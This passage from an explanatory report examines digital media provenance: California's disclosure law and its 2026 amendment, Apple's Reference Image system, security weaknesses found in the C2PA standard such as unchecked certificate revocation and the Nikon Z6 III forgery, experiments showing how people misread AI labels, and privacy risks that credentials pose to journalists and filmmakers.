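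The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance is a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a full year of non-compliance would cost a platform about $1.8 million, a negligible amount for Meta or Google. The penalty would be far larger if the court counted each affected file separately.

The same 2025 text requires makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders, from 1 January 2028, to embed a hidden record by default in what their devices capture. They must also let users choose whether to include the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. This covers only devices first produced for sale in California from that date, so cameras people already own don't have to change.

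The legislature changed the Act again on 30 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that Senate Bill 1000, which took effect immediately, extends the Act to all providers of publicly accessible generative AI, including those with up to a million monthly users, who were previously exempt. The bill still requires a hidden mark, which must now comply or work with recognised industry standards, but it no longer requires providers to offer users a visible label. Viewers will therefore depend even more on platforms to read the hidden mark and show them the result.

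### Apple's separate system

Apple announced the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026 with its own system for proving that a photograph is real, called Apple Reference Image (Apple, 2026). The photographer has to choose it, and it works on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max.

When someone switches to this mode, the camera sensor restarts in a restricted state and signs the raw pixel data before the phone's operating system can access it. The phone collects signed time stamps from Apple every 15 minutes on average and requests another after the picture. The photograph must have been taken between the last stamp before it and the one requested afterward. Apple calls the result a secure digital negative. If the owner later wants a viewable version, the phone sends the negative to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which check it, apply the minimum processing and sign the finished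 image.

Apple's Reference Image feature gives the owner an ordinary photograph to edit freely and a reference image of what the sensor recorded. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that anything erased from the photograph remains visible in the reference image. Gregory is the executive director of WITNESS, worked on the C2PA's assessment of possible harms, and received a briefing from Apple before the launch.

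Under the C2PA's approach, every editing tool signs its own step. Apple objects that one compromised tool can corrupt the history without a viewer noticing, and that a credential may tie a picture to a particular device or person. Every Reference Image carries the same Apple signature, so outsiders can't tell whether two came from the same phone. Apple is promoting a rival product, but Gregory, who has worked on the C2PA's side, considers Apple's capture method the most reliable yet. The drawbacks are that everyone has to trust Apple's servers and that a Reference Image doesn't record how the original was edited into the published picture.

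Apple's method doesn't establish whether the scene was real either. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) suggested that someone could photograph a screen showing a fake image. Apple runs a separate fraud check on the sensor data, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the check looks for this trick.

The launch is awkward for the CAI because its case rests on everyone using one open standard, and Apple, the maker of what it calls the world's most popular camera, has put its strongest guarantee in its own system. A news website would need to support both systems to display both kinds of proof. According to Gregory, Apple has promised that other companies' software will be able to show reference images, but platforms would still have to choose to show them.

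California's 2028 rules may push Apple back towards the common standard. They require devices to embed a record by default, and the record must follow a specification from an established standards body. An opt-in mode built on Apple's own signature seems to meet neither condition, so Apple will probably need to add something else to new iPhones by then.

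## What a valid credential proves and what it reveals about its maker

Showing credentials to more people helps only if those people can rely on them. Supporters and critics of the standard agree that a valid credential doesn't prove a picture is true. They disagree about whether it even reliably identifies who signed the record and confirms that the record is intact.

### The 2026 security analysis

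The most detailed challenge, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, appeared on 23 April 2026. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, a selection of validators and the rules of the conformance programme. They also carried out what they describe as the first formal-methods analysis of the standard's core protocols, modelling them mathematically to look for outcomes their designers did not intend. Nine of the eleven authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), and one at the US National Security Agency.

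By their reading, the standard makes only two security claims. A conforming validator should detect tampering with the credential, and it should detect changes to the file outside certain areas that the signer may leave unprotected. The authors add three goals that they consider essential for any provenance system:

- the signing device and the validator should agree on the time stamp;
- validators that use the same version of the standard and the same trust lists should agree on whether a credential is valid;
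- a validator should detect a change anywhere in the file.

They conclude that the standard achieves none of the five, and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

This is less sweeping than it sounds. The C2PA never promised the three added goals. In their summary, the authors attribute the failure of the two claimed goals to the handling of revoked certificates, which matters once somebody has misused a signing key. They do not fault the underlying cryptography. If nobody has compromised the camera that took the newspaper's flood picture, changing a pixel will still make the hash check fail.

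### Revoked certificates and the Nikon Z6 III

A company revokes a signing certificate when it learns that somebody has stolen or abused the key. The standard makes checking for revocations optional, and a validator that skips the check will keep accepting that key's signatures, including forgeries.

In August 2025 Nikon introduced its Authenticity Service on the Z6 III camera, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust, and released the firmware on 27 August. Adam Horshack, a photographer, soon found that the camera could sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service, as Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reported the next day. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

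Nikon then emailed its users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued for the service, so honest photographers also lost the proof attached to their pictures. But according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the available validation tools did not check for revocation by default, so Horshack's forgeries still passed. They failed when Horshack switched the check on. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, one of the CAI's open-source tools, to make the check automatic, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could.

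Seven months after Nikon's email, Golaszewski and colleagues reported that Adobe's inspection tool still showed the signature on one of these AI images as valid, while Verifieddit, another conforming validator, showed it as invalid. Neither tool showed the revocation. This is the most damaging example in the study, because Adobe leads the CAI and the forgery had been public since the previous September. Nikon's service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

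The C2PA made the revocation check optional for privacy reasons. The only method it permits is to ask an online service about the certificate, which can reveal to whoever runs the service that somebody is looking at media signed with it. Golaszewski and colleagues answer that a validator could instead download a list of revoked certificates and search it privately. The standard expressly forbids such lists. Privacy is a fair reason not to force every viewer to contact a server, but it doesn't explain a ban on the more private method.

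### Dates, places and conflicting answers

A trusted time stamp is supposed to show that a signature existed by a given time. Golaszewski and colleagues found that nothing in the signed data refers to the stamp, so someone can replace it without a validator detecting the change. In their test, the CAI's Verify site displayed the altered dates. A false date defeats one of the main uses of provenance, which is to expose old pictures passed off as new. They propose putting evidence of the time inside the signed data, where a change would be detected.

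Location has a similar problem. The standard lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the hash, so that a photographer can later delete the GPS coordinates without invalidating the credential. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores its coordinates in an excluded part. The authors changed the location on a Pixel picture, and a conforming validator displayed the false location with no warning. If the newspaper's flood picture came from this phone, someone could change its recorded location to another town. The authors suggest extra signatures as a safer way to allow deletions.

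Some credentials fail even without an attack. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Such failures are attributed partly to expired certificates. US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a credential that lasts only a year expires too soon.

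The conformance programme ought to catch unreliable validators, but the authors say it sets no security requirements for them and relies largely on what companies report about their own products, without examining the code. They studied an early version of the programme, 0.1, so some of this criticism may soon be out of date.

Krawetz is not a neutral critic. According to UMBC (2026), he develops forensic software, runs FotoForensics and has been evaluating the C2PA's work since 2021. He also created SEAL, a rival method of signing media. These ties are a reason to be careful with the study's broad conclusions, but much less of a reason to doubt its examples, which identify the products and the results they displayed.

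Golaszewski and colleagues say that the C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification, from January 2026, and that the Pixel 10 Pro also implements some of them. They say that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

### Microsoft's narrower promise

Microsoft helped found the C2PA and has an interest in the standard's success, but its researchers promise less than the CAI blog does. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) worked out what a validator could conclude by checking a file for a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a secure cloud service had created the file, signed it and applied all three techniques.

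Attacks and errors could produce 60 combinations of results. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in each of those, either the file still had a valid manifest with a matching hash, or its watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file.

Both situations require an exact match, and Microsoft differs from the blog on this point. Young and colleagues would put the shrunken copy of the flood picture, which the browser extension could match only by its fingerprint, in the low-confidence group. They recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, or at least separate the others clearly. By this standard, a watermark fully restores a lost credential only if the platform has not altered the picture itself.

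They also reject fingerprints as a way to establish high confidence. Two different pictures can produce the same fingerprint, so they recommend that a person review possible matches, which is expensive at scale. They would reserve fingerprints for investigators. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies followed the CAI in presenting fingerprint matching as a way to preserve a credential. The two groups disagree about whether an approximate match is good enough to show the public.

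The study's conclusion about cameras is harder to reconcile with the blog's celebration of each new model. Young and colleagues find that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance, because an owner with physical access may be able to interfere with the software that writes the record or make the key sign something it shouldn't. The Nikon case is an example of the second danger, since Horshack did not need to steal a key.

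Their remedy is a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware that the owner can't alter. They consider the problem fairly tractable on current phones, because Android and iOS can detect whether somebody has removed the system's built-in restrictions. Ordinary computers are much harder to secure. They still don't want people to give up on offline capture, because someone recording abuses during an internet shutdown may have no other choice.

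When Microsoft published the study, the C2PA had no guidance on how validators should show viewers the security level recorded in a signing certificate. A well-protected phone and a poorly protected camera could therefore look equally trustworthy to viewers.

Some camera makers are adding their own checks. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can verify that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a picture on a screen. This addresses the trick that developers raised about Apple's system, but as of December 2026 the service covers only still images.

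### How viewers misread accurate labels

Even an accurate record can mislead people. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. Suppose somebody wants to discredit the flood picture and uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to it. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture. If a platform reduces that record to a short AI label, viewers may dismiss the whole flood as fake. Stronger signatures wouldn't help, because nobody has forged anything. Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers the original picture and the area that changed.

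Experimental evidence suggests that people read too much into labels. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union, conducted in April 2025. Each participant saw 24 simulated social media posts and said whether they believed the claim in each one. Twelve claims were true and twelve were false, and each set had six human-made images and six AI-generated ones. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI image, and a third saw some labels on the wrong images.

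The labels helped a little with the posts they were meant for. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims when the AI image was labelled and 82.1% when it wasn't. But the groups that saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Overall they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, although that difference only just reached statistical significance.

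Participants seem to have treated the label as a verdict on the claim, though it showed only how the image was made. The setting was artificial, because the researchers asked people to look for false claims and wrote the true captions for the AI images themselves. People scrolling through a real feed would probably pay less attention, which could make them more likely to judge a claim by the label.

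The study tested plain "AI-Generated" labels, not full Content Credentials, so it doesn't show how people would react to a complete editing history. Its results still cast doubt on the hope that labelling AI media will protect people from deception in general. A real photograph of an old flood would have no AI label, and the results suggest that some viewers would trust it more for that reason. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend also finding ways to certify authentic media, which is closer to the CAI's original purpose. But they cite an earlier experiment in which people confused the credibility of provenance information with the credibility of the media itself, so a mark of authenticity could mislead people too.

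### The filmmaker whose name travels with the file

The privacy objection comes partly from inside the project. WITNESS helped write the CAI's 2020 white paper, and Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS co-chairs the C2PA's Threats and Harms Task Force, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jacobo Castellanos*. On 8 July 2026 WITNESS released a report by Castellanos that uses seven scenarios to explore how credentials could expose the people who make or check media. Castellanos still calls provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust", but wants stronger safeguards around it.

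Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes one of the scenarios at length. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports the standard because her foreign distributors require it. During installation, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software then uses the separate identity extension to add her account details to every file she exports. She could turn this off, but the option is in an advanced menu she has never opened.

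She later films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but her name is attached to it. The story is invented, but it could happen without hacking, a fault in the standard or any use of AI.

C2PA (2025) says it aims for "opt-in" adoption that meets privacy requirements and takes account of human rights. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* adds that people can sign anonymously or under a pseudonym and can redact information from a credential.

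The filmmaker had all of these protections and still lost her anonymity. Opting in offers little protection when a distributor requires the software and the software adds the name by default. Redaction helps only people who know there is something to remove. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* describes how poor implementation in newsrooms can also reveal identities, locations or equipment when journalists in the field may be in physical danger.

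Leaving out the name may not be enough either. In another WITNESS scenario, a human rights organisation removes identifying details from footage shot in a conflict zone, but the record still shows which tool signed it. The organisation has publicly signed other work with the same unusual tool, so a government can connect the footage to it. The organisation would be much harder to identify if it used a tool with millions of users.

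Google has tried to reduce this risk on the Pixel 10 by using a new certificate for each photograph. Paquin, who also worked on the Microsoft study, explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* (2026) that this stops people who check the pictures from linking them through the certificate, but doesn't stop the certificate's issuer from doing so. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026), which compares the WITNESS work with the UMBC analysis, notes that editing-tool versions and sequences of edits can still connect pictures to one device.

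McCollum also sees a conflict between the two critiques. WITNESS fears that credentials will build up into a long-term profile of a photographer, while the UMBC team found that some credentials stop validating within a year. An expired credential is weaker evidence, but that gives the photographer limited protection because anyone with the file can still read the name or location in it.

People who check a picture can also leave traces. The UMBC researchers found that verification websites receive the whole uploaded file, the user's IP address and the time of the check. Even some validators that run on the user's device contacted a server every minute during a session. Using these tools could therefore reveal which footage an investigator was examining, and for how long. The C2PA's opt-in principle protects the maker of a file, but WITNESS says that the specifications give viewers no way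 to consent to this kind of logging or opt out of it.

In the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, Kaye and Dixon treat credential metadata as a new source of data for others to store and use, and examine its connections to outside databases and identity systems. The core specification doesn't contain the rules for identity, so a photographer's privacy also depends on extensions and products that it doesn't control.

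Laws could make these options mandatory. WITNESS warns that, without any change to the specifications, a government could require journalists to register with a national authority before publishing credentialed work. The C2PA's own *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists, among possible harms, laws that force journalists to identify themselves.

The European and Californian rules do not go that far. They require neither the software default nor the distributor's demand that revealed the filmmaker's name. WITNESS thinks the more likely near-term danger is a well-meaning regulator who requires credentials without understanding what else the software will record. Castellanos Rivadeneira (2025), in *Human Rights In Standards*, recommends continued oversight after a standard is finished, since the choices that exposed the filmmaker came later, when companies turned the standard into products.
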